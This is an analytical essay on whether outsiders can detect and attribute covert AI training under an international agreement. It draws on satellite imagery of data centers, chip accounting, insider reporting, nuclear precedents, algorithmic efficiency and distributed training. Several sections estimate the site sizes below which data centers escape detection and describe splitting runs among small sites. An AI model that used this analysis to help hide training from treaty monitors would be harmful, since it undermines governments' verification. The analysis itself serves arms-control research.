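The difference in efficiency matters for detection because satellite images show cooling and electrical equipment, which grows with power. Matching Colossus 2's computing capacity at Horinger's efficiency would take about 2.3 gigawatts, or nearly 14 Horingers, each with its own rooftop cooling towers. A smaller project with ten thousand H100-equivalents would need 8.5 MW at Colossus 2's efficiency and 21 MW at Horinger's. American export controls have kept Huawei behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency, so Chinese developers who use Huawei's chips need more conspicuous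 sites for the same work.

The figure of 2.1 kilowatts is an estimate that largely reflects Epoch AI's assumptions about the hardware, because no outsider has counted Horinger's chips or read its electricity meter. Figures in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, about another Inner Mongolian site thought to use the 910C, imply a ratio of 1.8 kilowatts. Both ratios are more than double Colossus 2's.

An analyst who knows only how much power each site has can also misjudge which has more computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 ranks below it despite having more computing capacity.

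### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) compares satellite images of two sites with the public record. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, had contributed to Epoch AI's catalogue, so the study isn't a fully independent test of Epoch's methods.

One of the sites is a 100 MW data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the previous day confirms this. Khazna's later announcements were less reliable. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and part of the main building had no visible framework in late August. The author acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures".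 Khazna had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it changed the date for the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

The images of Ajman also show how little an analyst can learn early on. In May 2024, five months before the announcement, the site had two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. An analyst could have noticed the construction but would have had no reason to connect it with AI.

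The other site is Colossus 1 in Memphis, built by Elon Musk's company xAI before SpaceX absorbed it. In 2024, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35, and xAI began to remove the extra ones after public complaints. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. A third substation was also visible, about the same size as one that the local electricity company had rated at 150 MW, suggesting that it would supply a similar amount. This matched the electricity company's announcement of another 150 MW for the site. In both cases the images were useful because somebody had already published a figure to compare them with.

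The study describes several limits on what images can do without such records. They do not show chips, server racks or indoor chillers. An analyst can count cooling towers but cannot tell how fast their fans are spinning. A substation next to a data center may serve a neighbour. Clouds can hide a site, and recent sharp images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. After construction, the outside of a data center changes so little that the Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images a poor way to follow its operation. The moving fans at Horinger do show that a building is running, but not how hard the computers are working. Thermal cameras might do better. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish areas of heat 3.5 metres across.

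The author also doubts that analysts could find large data centers without prior leads, because the buildings may look too generic. Epoch AI has had some success. Its analysts came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers while looking for a Meta site in an Ohio business park, though they already had good reason to search there. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

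Nobody hid Horinger, so its success as a test case is weak evidence that satellites can measure sites whose owners try to conceal them. Epoch AI's catalogue covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026.

### The owner, the customer and the model

Epoch AI lists who owns a site's chips separately from who uses them. According to its *Colossus 1*, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of that site's capacity, but the chips still belonged to SpaceX's AI business. Satellite images of the site from before and after the deal would have looked much the same.

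That deal was public, but many are not. An earlier version of Epoch AI's methodology, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, described the arrangement between an AI company and its landlord as "sometimes secret", and the current version describes it as "often secret". Even when the owner is obvious, the user may be a guess. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* names Google as the owner but lists its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, as a speculative user. For Bayin Ulanqab, both the owner and the user are speculative. The fourth column below is IT power divided by computing capacity.

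| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | Chip owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 | 2.1 | Huawei | None named |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 123,000 | 221 | 1.8 | ByteDance (speculative) | ByteDance (speculative) |
| Google Omaha | 199,000 | 237 | 1.2 | Google | Google DeepMind (speculative) |
| Colossus 1 | 276,000 | 340 | 1.2 | SpaceX | Anthropic |
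| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 | 0.85 | SpaceX | Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceX |

Chinese data centers are often harder to attribute. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, note that the country's biggest data center tenant files no annual report with American regulators and that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15. Visiting a site does not necessarily identify its users either. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026), in *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, toured an 800 MW campus in Ulanqab and described its future occupants only as "two internet giants", though they may know more than they published. The campus also has no central chillers, which could complicate an estimate based on counting cooling equipment.

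Images show even less about what the chips are doing, and Huawei's servers at Horinger are suited to both training and inference. Outsiders tend to learn what a data center is used for from human sources. TechNode (2026), for instance, cited unnamed insiders when it reported that DeepSeek intends to use a planned site in Inner Mongolia to serve its models, not train them.

A training run could also begin and end between two satellite images. A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would occupy ten thousand H100s for three months, would take Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents about eleven days at the same share of their rated speed. The 19,000 in the first building could have finished it in under seven weeks, and Epoch AI's timeline has no entry for almost nine months after that building was first seen running. More frequent images would have shown the fans turning on more dates, but the fans would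 look the same whether the building was training a model or serving a chatbot.

The four questions have different answers for the data center and for any training run inside it. Outsiders noticed the data center during construction, recognised it as an AI site and know that Huawei owns the chips. Huawei could hardly deny this because it published some of the evidence itself. But no public evidence shows whether anyone has trained a frontier model there. If a Chinese laboratory released a frontier model, Huawei could plausibly deny that the training took place at Horinger, and the laboratory could deny having been a customer.

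Epoch AI knows the organisation and the building at Horinger, but an investigator would probably need a contract, an informant or intercepted messages to connect a particular model to the site. Mandiant had the opposite problem in Shanghai, where it had years of evidence about the hacking and needed to work out which organisation was behind it.

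## How small a hidden data center must be to escape detection

Horinger was an easy target because nobody tried to hide it. A government that had agreed to limit AI training and wanted to cheat would build something smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten try to work out how much smaller it would have to be. They divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored buildings, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the permitted amount of computing falls, because in the other two tasks inspectors already know the chips exist.

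Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. They estimate what a search for hidden sites would find, using mostly manufacturers' designs and an American survey of commercial buildings, but did not conduct a search themselves.

Even the smaller data centers could matter under a strict agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the lowest of the limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The table shows how long each site would take, at 40% of its chips' peak speed, to reach that limit and to complete the earlier example run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

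| H100-equivalents | Power at 1 kW each | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 9 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 3 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 2.4 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 24 years |

### Cooling towers, chillers and a container

CoreWeave's data center in Chester, Virginia, is close to the largest of these sizes. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* lists it at 88,000 H100-equivalents and 82 MW of IT power. The analysts could tell that one building was running from the coloured ghosting of its cooling-tower fans in satellite imagery. Few other buildings use so much electricity. Cryptocurrency mines are probably the easiest to confuse with such a site, since they are also full of computers that run day and night. The 137 American mines have an estimated total capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average, and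 some reach 500 MW.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat. It would normally use rows of tall cooling towers on the ground or a large water-cooled chiller plant, equipment that is economical only above 5 to 10 MW. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside such a small building is therefore unusual enough to attract an analyst's attention.

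The United States had about 5.9 million commercial buildings in 2018, according to its Energy Information Administration, so three per cent of the smaller ones is still well over 150,000 buildings with a cooling tower of some kind. Many of these towers are presumably compact rooftop units, which an analyst would have to tell apart from the taller arrays that an AI site needs.

A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers. Manufacturers' designs for 1 MW data centers use air-cooled chillers, which are long horizontal boxes on the roof or a concrete pad, like those at hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices. About 3% of American commercial buildings, or nearly 180,000, have central chillers, which makes chillers about as rare as cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten's case for a sharp drop in visibility therefore depends on a chiller looking more ordinary on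 a mid-size building than an array of towers does beside a small one. Electricity use doesn't distinguish the data center either, because a large hospital or a cold store can also draw a steady megawatt. The world has somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers of at least this size, a wide range that mainly reflects how little they have been counted.

A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Its outdoor cooling equipment looks like ordinary commercial air conditioning, and 43% of American commercial buildings, about 2.5 million, have packaged units of that kind. Its power draw of 100 kilowatts would not stand out, because millions of business customers use a similar amount.

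Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centers nobody is trying to hide remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. What a satellite can see depends on a site's power rather than its chip count, and 10 MW will run more H100-equivalents as chips improve.

### The test behind the 10 MW line

Most of the direct evidence for the 10 MW threshold comes from one test of Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that uses satellite images to identify data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

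Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large data centers were in the sample, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. If the program recognised ten out of ten, the true miss rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), compared with about 3% if it recognised 100 out of 100.

They do not give a false-alarm rate either, which matters at least as much for a search. Suppose the program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a hundred. A search covering a million buildings would produce about 10,000 false alarms, at least seven times the estimated number of data centers above 10 MW worldwide. Analysts would have to check each flagged building by other means.

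The largest site that the program missed had a capacity of 3.2 MW, and the sample apparently included no sites between that and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses is also a small sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of ten thousand rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies, or researchers who put in more effort, may be able to find smaller sites. Engineering evidence gives the figure some independent support, because the change from towers to chillers happens at roughly the same size. The figure is probably right to within a factor of two or three for sites that nobody has hidden, but it would be a mistake for a treaty to treat it as a measured value.

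Recognising a data center in an image is also easier than finding one somewhere in a country. 404 Media reported Epoch AI's warning that its own search may miss many data centers below 100 MW, which together could hold significant computing power. Clymer's program succeeded at a tenth of that size. Epoch AI starts from news reports and public records, which contain less information about smaller projects, while a classifier can run on any image. A government could buy images of a rival's entire territory and search them all, if it could handle the false alarms.

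### When the owner is hiding

All of this assumes that the owner makes no effort to hide the data center. If the owner does try to hide it, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They call this part of their analysis under-investigated and very uncertain.

Among the physical detection methods examined in detail, only satellites work without any access to the other country. Aircraft take much sharper pictures, but a state can close its airspace. Electricity records are useful only if the utility hands them over and the site takes its power from the grid. Seismic and acoustic sensors have to be close to the suspected building, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching. Radio and network intercepts reveal little about training because most of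 the traffic never leaves the building.

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining independent methods. If satellites and power records each missed three sites in ten, together they would miss only about one in eleven, provided that the misses were unrelated. That may be roughly true for sites that nobody has hidden. But a state that hides a data center from satellites will presumably also try to hide its power use, so both methods are likely to miss the same sites.

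Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that only a well-resourced state willing to accept large costs and delays could train on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. They also conclude that outsiders would be most likely to notice such a data center during construction and maintenance.

No search can reduce the chance of a hidden site to zero, so governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. An article in War on the Rocks compares this with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, in which Washington and Moscow could not agree on a number of inspections. Each side's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept and had not come from a seismologist. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that would have needed intrusive inspection. Being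 unable to rule out a hidden site could likewise sink an AI agreement or be tolerable, depending on what the parties believe 50,000 hidden chips could do.

### Following the chips

An alternative is to track the chips from manufacture, since they pass through very few companies before anyone can hide them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, partly for this reason and partly because developers may learn to divide a run among many sites.

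The current accounts are incomplete. Of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to an owning company. These figures are evidently in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents and calls that roughly a quarter of the world's total. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners whom the data do not list individually, and 3.36 million belong to "other" customers, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes as buyers outside the largest cloud companies, the leading AI developers and China.

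Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They give this figure as an order of magnitude, without deriving it, and also treat it as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is very loose, because a million H100-equivalents is about twelve times the size of Horinger, or nine-tenths the size of Colossus 2, and it's hard to believe that anyone is hiding a cluster that large. The figure is more informative about the total unaccounted for. A million would be enough for ten hidden sites of 100,000 or a hundred of 10,000, and the hundred smaller sites would be much harder to rule out using satellite images.

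The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a lower estimate as part of a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. According to the estimate, quoted in a comment below the group's post *Additional Research for Plan A*, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the agreement and that the United States enforced it competently. Those shares of today's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would be 20,000 to 280,000, although the scenario is set in a future with far more computing power. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay about the scenario, similarly says that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

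A million is about 5% of the present total, so the two estimates differ by a factor of at least 3.5. They differ partly because Koopmanschap and Barten start from public information, while the AI Futures Project assumes that governments can demand customer records from Nvidia and TSMC. Neither figure comes from a test in which one group hid chips and another looked for them. The AI Futures Project writes that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that their uncertainty remains substantial.

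Chip accounting can identify an owner from sales records without showing where the chips are, whereas at Horinger the analysts measured the buildings to estimate the chips. Epoch AI could therefore name the owners of 78% of the world's capacity when its catalogue of buildings still covered only 15%. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, so knowing the owner does not settle who uses them. If chips are smuggled, the last name in the official records is the wrong one.

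### People who know

Every data center also has builders, suppliers of cooling equipment and servers, and technicians who know about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. It treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to these methods.

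An informant, such as a technician, may know things that satellite images can't show, including whether the chips are training a model or serving customers, who gives the orders, and which company pays the staff. For attribution, one well-placed and truthful employee could be more useful than years of images. But it is hard to get an employee to talk, and then to know whether to believe them.

Researchers disagree about how reliably whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart think they are likely to be effective and note their strong precedents. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, call their effectiveness unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the accomplices can lie. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which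 have the most people to interview.

Suppose each person who knows about a site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is over 99% with 500 people, 18% with 20, and 5% with five. Real insiders are not independent. A state can choose them for their loyalty and threaten all of them at once, so 500 carefully selected people may keep a secret much better than this calculation suggests. Even so, a site is probably more likely to be reported when more people know about it.

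Smaller sites need fewer people partly because less goes wrong. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, mostly from faulty hardware. At the same rate per chip, a site with 1,000 H100s would have an interruption every two days, and one with 100 every three weeks. A couple of technicians could look after the smallest site. It would also need fewer parts, and might never need a building permit or a power connection large enough for anyone to ask what it was for.

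Human sources therefore miss data centers below roughly the same size as satellites do. They are still a useful second check on larger sites, because people who work in a building can tell it isn't a warehouse even if it looks like one from above.

Outsiders can also seldom examine what spies find. Baker and colleagues note that third parties have more trouble verifying intelligence than other kinds of evidence. If an informant named the owner of a secret data center, the government would have to choose between publishing its proof and protecting its source, as governments already do with hacking.

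### Natanz, Al Kibar and Fordow

Covert nuclear sites are the closest historical precedent for how long a hidden data center might stay secret. Iran began building its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2001, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and an exiled opposition group revealed it in August 2002. Syria began building its reactor at Al Kibar in about 2001, and it stayed secret until 2007, when Israel bombed it. Iran's second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, became public in September 2009. Iran said work there had started in 2007, but the IAEA suspected from satellite images that construction took place between 2002 and 2004 and resumed in 2006.

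| Site | Construction began | Publicly exposed or attacked | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | 2001 | 2002 | 1–2 |
| Al Kibar | About 2001 | 2007 | About 6 |
| Fordow | 2007 by Iran's account, possibly 2002 | 2009 | 2–7 |

These times are upper limits on how long the sites stayed hidden, because intelligence agencies may have known about them much earlier. American officials said afterwards that they had been watching Fordow for years. At Al Kibar, American analysts had noticed a large unexplained building in satellite images but could not be sure it was a reactor until they obtained photographs taken on the ground, including some of the interior. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that AI sites below 10 MW would likewise be detected but not recognised.

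It is encouraging that none of the three plants was in full operation when outsiders exposed or destroyed it. But enrichment plants and reactors take years to build and years more to produce enough material for a weapon. At Horinger, about 20 months passed between the first land clearing and the first building known to be running, and a training run may take only a few months more. If a secret data center took as long to expose as Al Kibar did, the training would probably be over long before then. The three cases also include only plants that were discovered, and there is no way to know whether others stayed hidden.

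Finding the site was most of the attribution problem in these cases. Few besides governments build reactors, so a reactor in the Syrian desert had one plausible owner. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, and the IAEA took until May 2011, almost four years after the bombing, to conclude that it very likely was. A 10 MW building full of AI chips might belong to an army, a bank, a cloud company or a landlord who has never asked what the tenant does. An analyst who found an unmarked one would still need land records, a chip seller's invoices or an insider to establish whose it was.

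## How cheaper and divided training shrinks a run

Finding every data center with more than 10,000 chips would be of limited use if developers could train dangerous models on 1,000. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power, and some have begun to divide runs among distant sites. Both trends could leave investigators with less to find. The size of the effect depends on who is training the model and how close it must be to the frontier.

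### Ten months on 10,000 chips

Consider a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size above which a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report their training. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the run achieves 40% of that speed, the sum is:

- 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10^14 operations per chip per second
- 3.96 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds = 3.42 × 10^19 operations per chip per day
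- 10^26 ÷ (3.42 × 10^19) = 2.9 million chip-days

A chip-day is one chip working for one day. The run would take 100,000 chips about a month, 10,000 chips almost ten months, and 1,000 chips eight years.

Forty per cent may be too high, especially for a developer with inferior equipment. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for most training on the H800. This chip is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed but slower connections. At those rates the run would take between 3.3 and 7.8 million chip-days.

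### Six times less computing each year

The run also shrinks as algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, then related that score to training compute:

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains by training on more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family Meta used the same methods and data, so differences in capability should come mainly from compute. The average k was 0.168, and among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep capability constant, a developer could therefore reduce the natural logarithm of FLOP by 1.77 a year (0.297 ÷ 0.168), which means dividing the FLOP by about six each year.

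Over two years, the compute needed falls by a factor of 6 × 6 = 36. The example run shrinks from 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or from 2.9 million chip-days to about 81,000. A thousand H100s could then finish it in about 80 days instead of eight years. They would draw about a megawatt, well below the power at which satellites are likely to pick out a data center.

The result depends heavily on the yearly rate. Ho and colleagues give a range from no gain to fiftyfold, mostly because the Llama families imply very different values of k. They get about ninefold if they follow the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses an older estimate of about threefold.

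| Yearly efficiency gain | Total saving after two years | Time for 1,000 H100s to match the 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8 years |
| 3× | 9× | 11 months |
| 6× | 36× | 81 days |
| 9× | 81× | 36 days |
| 50× | 2,500× | About a day |

The threefold row matters more than the last row, which is not a credible forecast. Under the threefold assumption, a site with 1,000 chips would have to run for almost a year, or wait about another year for better algorithms.

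The calculation also assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test. Some improvements help large runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a new design cuts the cost of training by only a tenth at 10^20 FLOP but by three-quarters at 10^25. A small developer that adopted such methods would then gain less from them than frontier developers did. But the example run shrinks by less than a factor of 100, so this error is probably smaller than the uncertainty in the yearly rate.

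A hidden project would also have to learn the better algorithms, which companies often keep secret. But Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, so a developer who can train on a stronger model's answers may need even less computing than the table suggests.

### Frontier models below 10^26

A run of 10^26 FLOP is large even by the standards of late 2026. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. His count includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes.

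Under the earlier assumptions, 20,000 H100s, about a thousandth of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, could complete any run below 10^26 FLOP in under five months. An investigator who assumed that every frontier model came from one of the few largest data centers would therefore search too few sites.

McCandlish drew a similar conclusion for regulation, saying that a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models and that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 since June, according to IT之家. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data. If Anthropic is right, a rival may have needed a bigger run to train a model of similar ability.

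The disclosure worried some supporters of international limits on AI. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argued that the disclosure undermines Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an agreement between the United States and China. Plan A would make algorithmic progress public, on the assumption that governments are monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit it. If the necessary clusters are smaller than expected, publishing the algorithms would help covert projects too.

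Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, pointed out that "most" does not rule out larger runs for Anthropic's strongest models. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that algorithms discovered since then could reduce this to 10^26. These are an outsider's guesses, but if they are right, copying Fable 5.0 with those algorithms would still occupy 10,000 H100s for almost ten months, at a site about large enough for detection to start to become practical.

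Another recent disclosure suggests that models are improving faster, but it provides less evidence about the cost of a given capability. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how poorly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning begins. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the nonprofit evaluator METR, calculated that the loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast as the earlier rate of 0.022 a year.

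A developer can reduce the loss with a larger run as well as with better algorithms, so it doesn't follow that training has become seven times cheaper. The earlier period may also be a poor baseline. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly observes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same on this measure as GPT-4, a model nearly three years older. A company working through its own backlog can improve very quickly for a while. None of this contradicts Anthropic's figure, which is more useful for attribution because it gives the size of actual runs.

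### What the rest of the company needs

Frontier developers have used better algorithms to train stronger models rather than to make do with fewer chips, and they have bought or rented more hardware at the same time. This is a good reason to doubt that they will soon be hard to detect.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. Anthropic had about 1.2 million by then. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

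The final training run takes up a small share of a developer's computing capacity. Anthropic's entire capacity at the end of 2025 could have completed the 10^26 run in two and a half days, if the company could have devoted every chip to it. Before a final run, researchers also use chips to test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data, and train models that they never release. Some runs fail. Once the model is finished, the company needs chips to serve it to customers.

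Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with total spending on computing for research and development. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024. At two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they made up 12.3% and 22.6% respectively. The figures for the Chinese companies have wide margins of error because they combine documents from the companies' Hong Kong stock exchange listings with Epoch AI's estimates of the size of their runs.

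If the 10^26 run were a company's only finished model in a year and made up 9.6% of its research computing, the whole research programme would take about 30 million chip-days. Serving customers could double that, since OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving in 2025. The company would then need roughly 170,000 H100s all year, about 20 times as many as the final run alone needs.

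A latecomer can skip much of this work because the leading companies have already found out which ideas fail, and some of what they learn reaches competitors through publications, rumours, and the behaviour of their models. MiniMax's high ratio fits this explanation, but Z.ai was also behind the frontier and its ratio was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. A secret project also needs no chips to serve customers.

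The table spreads each total over one year, at one kilowatt per H100. The latecomer starts two years after the original run and benefits from the sixfold yearly gain. The row that includes experiments uses MiniMax's ratio.

| What the chips are for | Chip-days | H100s needed for a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10^26 run alone | 2.9 million | 8,000 | 8 MW |
| The run and the research behind it | 30 million | 84,000 | 84 MW |
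| The run, the research and customers | 61 million | 170,000 | 170 MW |
| A latecomer's final run alone | 81,000 | 220 | 0.2 MW |
| A latecomer's run and experiments | 360,000 | 1,000 | 1 MW |

The difference between 170 MW and 1 MW explains much of the disagreement over whether outsiders can attribute AI training. A frontier company is conspicuous because of everything around the run, though outsiders may be unable to distinguish a single run from the company's other work. A latecomer may not have a site that outsiders would notice.

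Which of them matters more depends on the danger. A state that fears falling behind a rival's most powerful model has to watch the frontier, where projects still occupy enormous sites. But training a model with a fixed dangerous ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, takes less hardware every year. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP could be reached with only 100 H100s running for three months a little more than three years later. If it improves threefold a year, that would take over five years.

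The latecomer may not need to train anything, however. In 2025, Epoch AI expected frontier capabilities to become widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, because open-weight models were so close behind. Someone content with older capabilities could then download a model for free. A secret 1,000-chip run makes most sense if governments have stopped developers from publishing strong models, or if the published models lack a particular ability.

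### Dividing a run among distant sites

Better algorithms reduce the total computing a training run needs, while distributed training spreads the same computing across more sites. Developers usually keep the chips close together because the chips have to combine their updates to the weights at every step. In data parallelism, the simplest arrangement, several groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model and process different examples.

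The corrections are about as large as the model. For a model with 100 billion weights stored in two bytes each, one set takes up 200 gigabytes and takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the computing in each step took ten seconds, the chips would be idle 94% of the time. Developers may also split individual layers of a model among chips, which then have to exchange data several times within each step.

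Distance also adds delay. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, Epoch AI's Ege Erdil explains that light travels through optical fibre at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and that long routes involve more equipment that has to load and unload the data. He considers it almost impossible to train a frontier model over a network of ordinary computers.

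Distributed low-communication training (DiLoCo) lets sites synchronize less often. Each site starts with the same weights and trains its own copy for perhaps several hundred steps. The sites then exchange and combine their weight changes, and start again from the result. With an exchange every 500 steps, the chips in the example would compute for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 160, losing only 3% of their time.

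The exchanges may be rare enough to work over long-distance connections, but the copies diverge between exchanges, and the finished model may be worse than one trained in a single place. The early experiments that Seferis and Fist reviewed achieved similar performance to ordinary training with about 500 times less communication, but they covered only models with 100 million to 1 billion weights, on four servers with eight H100s each.

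Researchers had trained a model with 10 billion weights in this way by the time Transformer's article appeared, and larger runs have probably followed. The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × number of weights × number of tokens (fragments of text). Even with a very generous 10 trillion tokens, a 10-billion-weight model would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the example run, so success at that size is weak evidence about a secret frontier run.

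Large companies already divide training among data centers in a more conventional way, paying for fast links so that the sites can exchange data often. Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, though it did not say how many or how far apart they were. Microsoft has signed contracts worth over $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its sites, according to Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis. These projects are not well hidden, even though they are spread out.

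### Whether the pieces stay visible

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that fears about decentralised training are overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough data centers for a frontier run, even one split across several sites. Each site would still be too big to keep secret, and laying fibre between them would require large construction projects. Governments could also track the companies' chip purchases.

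This argument works better for a run that needs several gigawatts, the size the article expected by 2030, than for the models Anthropic described. A developer could divide 10,000 H100s among ten sites of a megawatt each, and outsiders might not recognise any of them. If a DiLoCo-style method worked at that scale, the sites would not need enormous new fibre connections. The latecomer's 1,000 chips could fit in ten shipping containers.

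But splitting a run also gives investigators more sites to find. If each site had an independent 3% chance of discovery, investigators would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 sites, but only a 26% chance of finding at least one of ten. Finding one site could also expose others. With data parallelism, every site holds a complete copy of the model and regularly exchanges data with other sites, and investigators could trace those exchanges to find them. A divided run may therefore be harder to notice from above but easier to uncover once an inspector enters one site.

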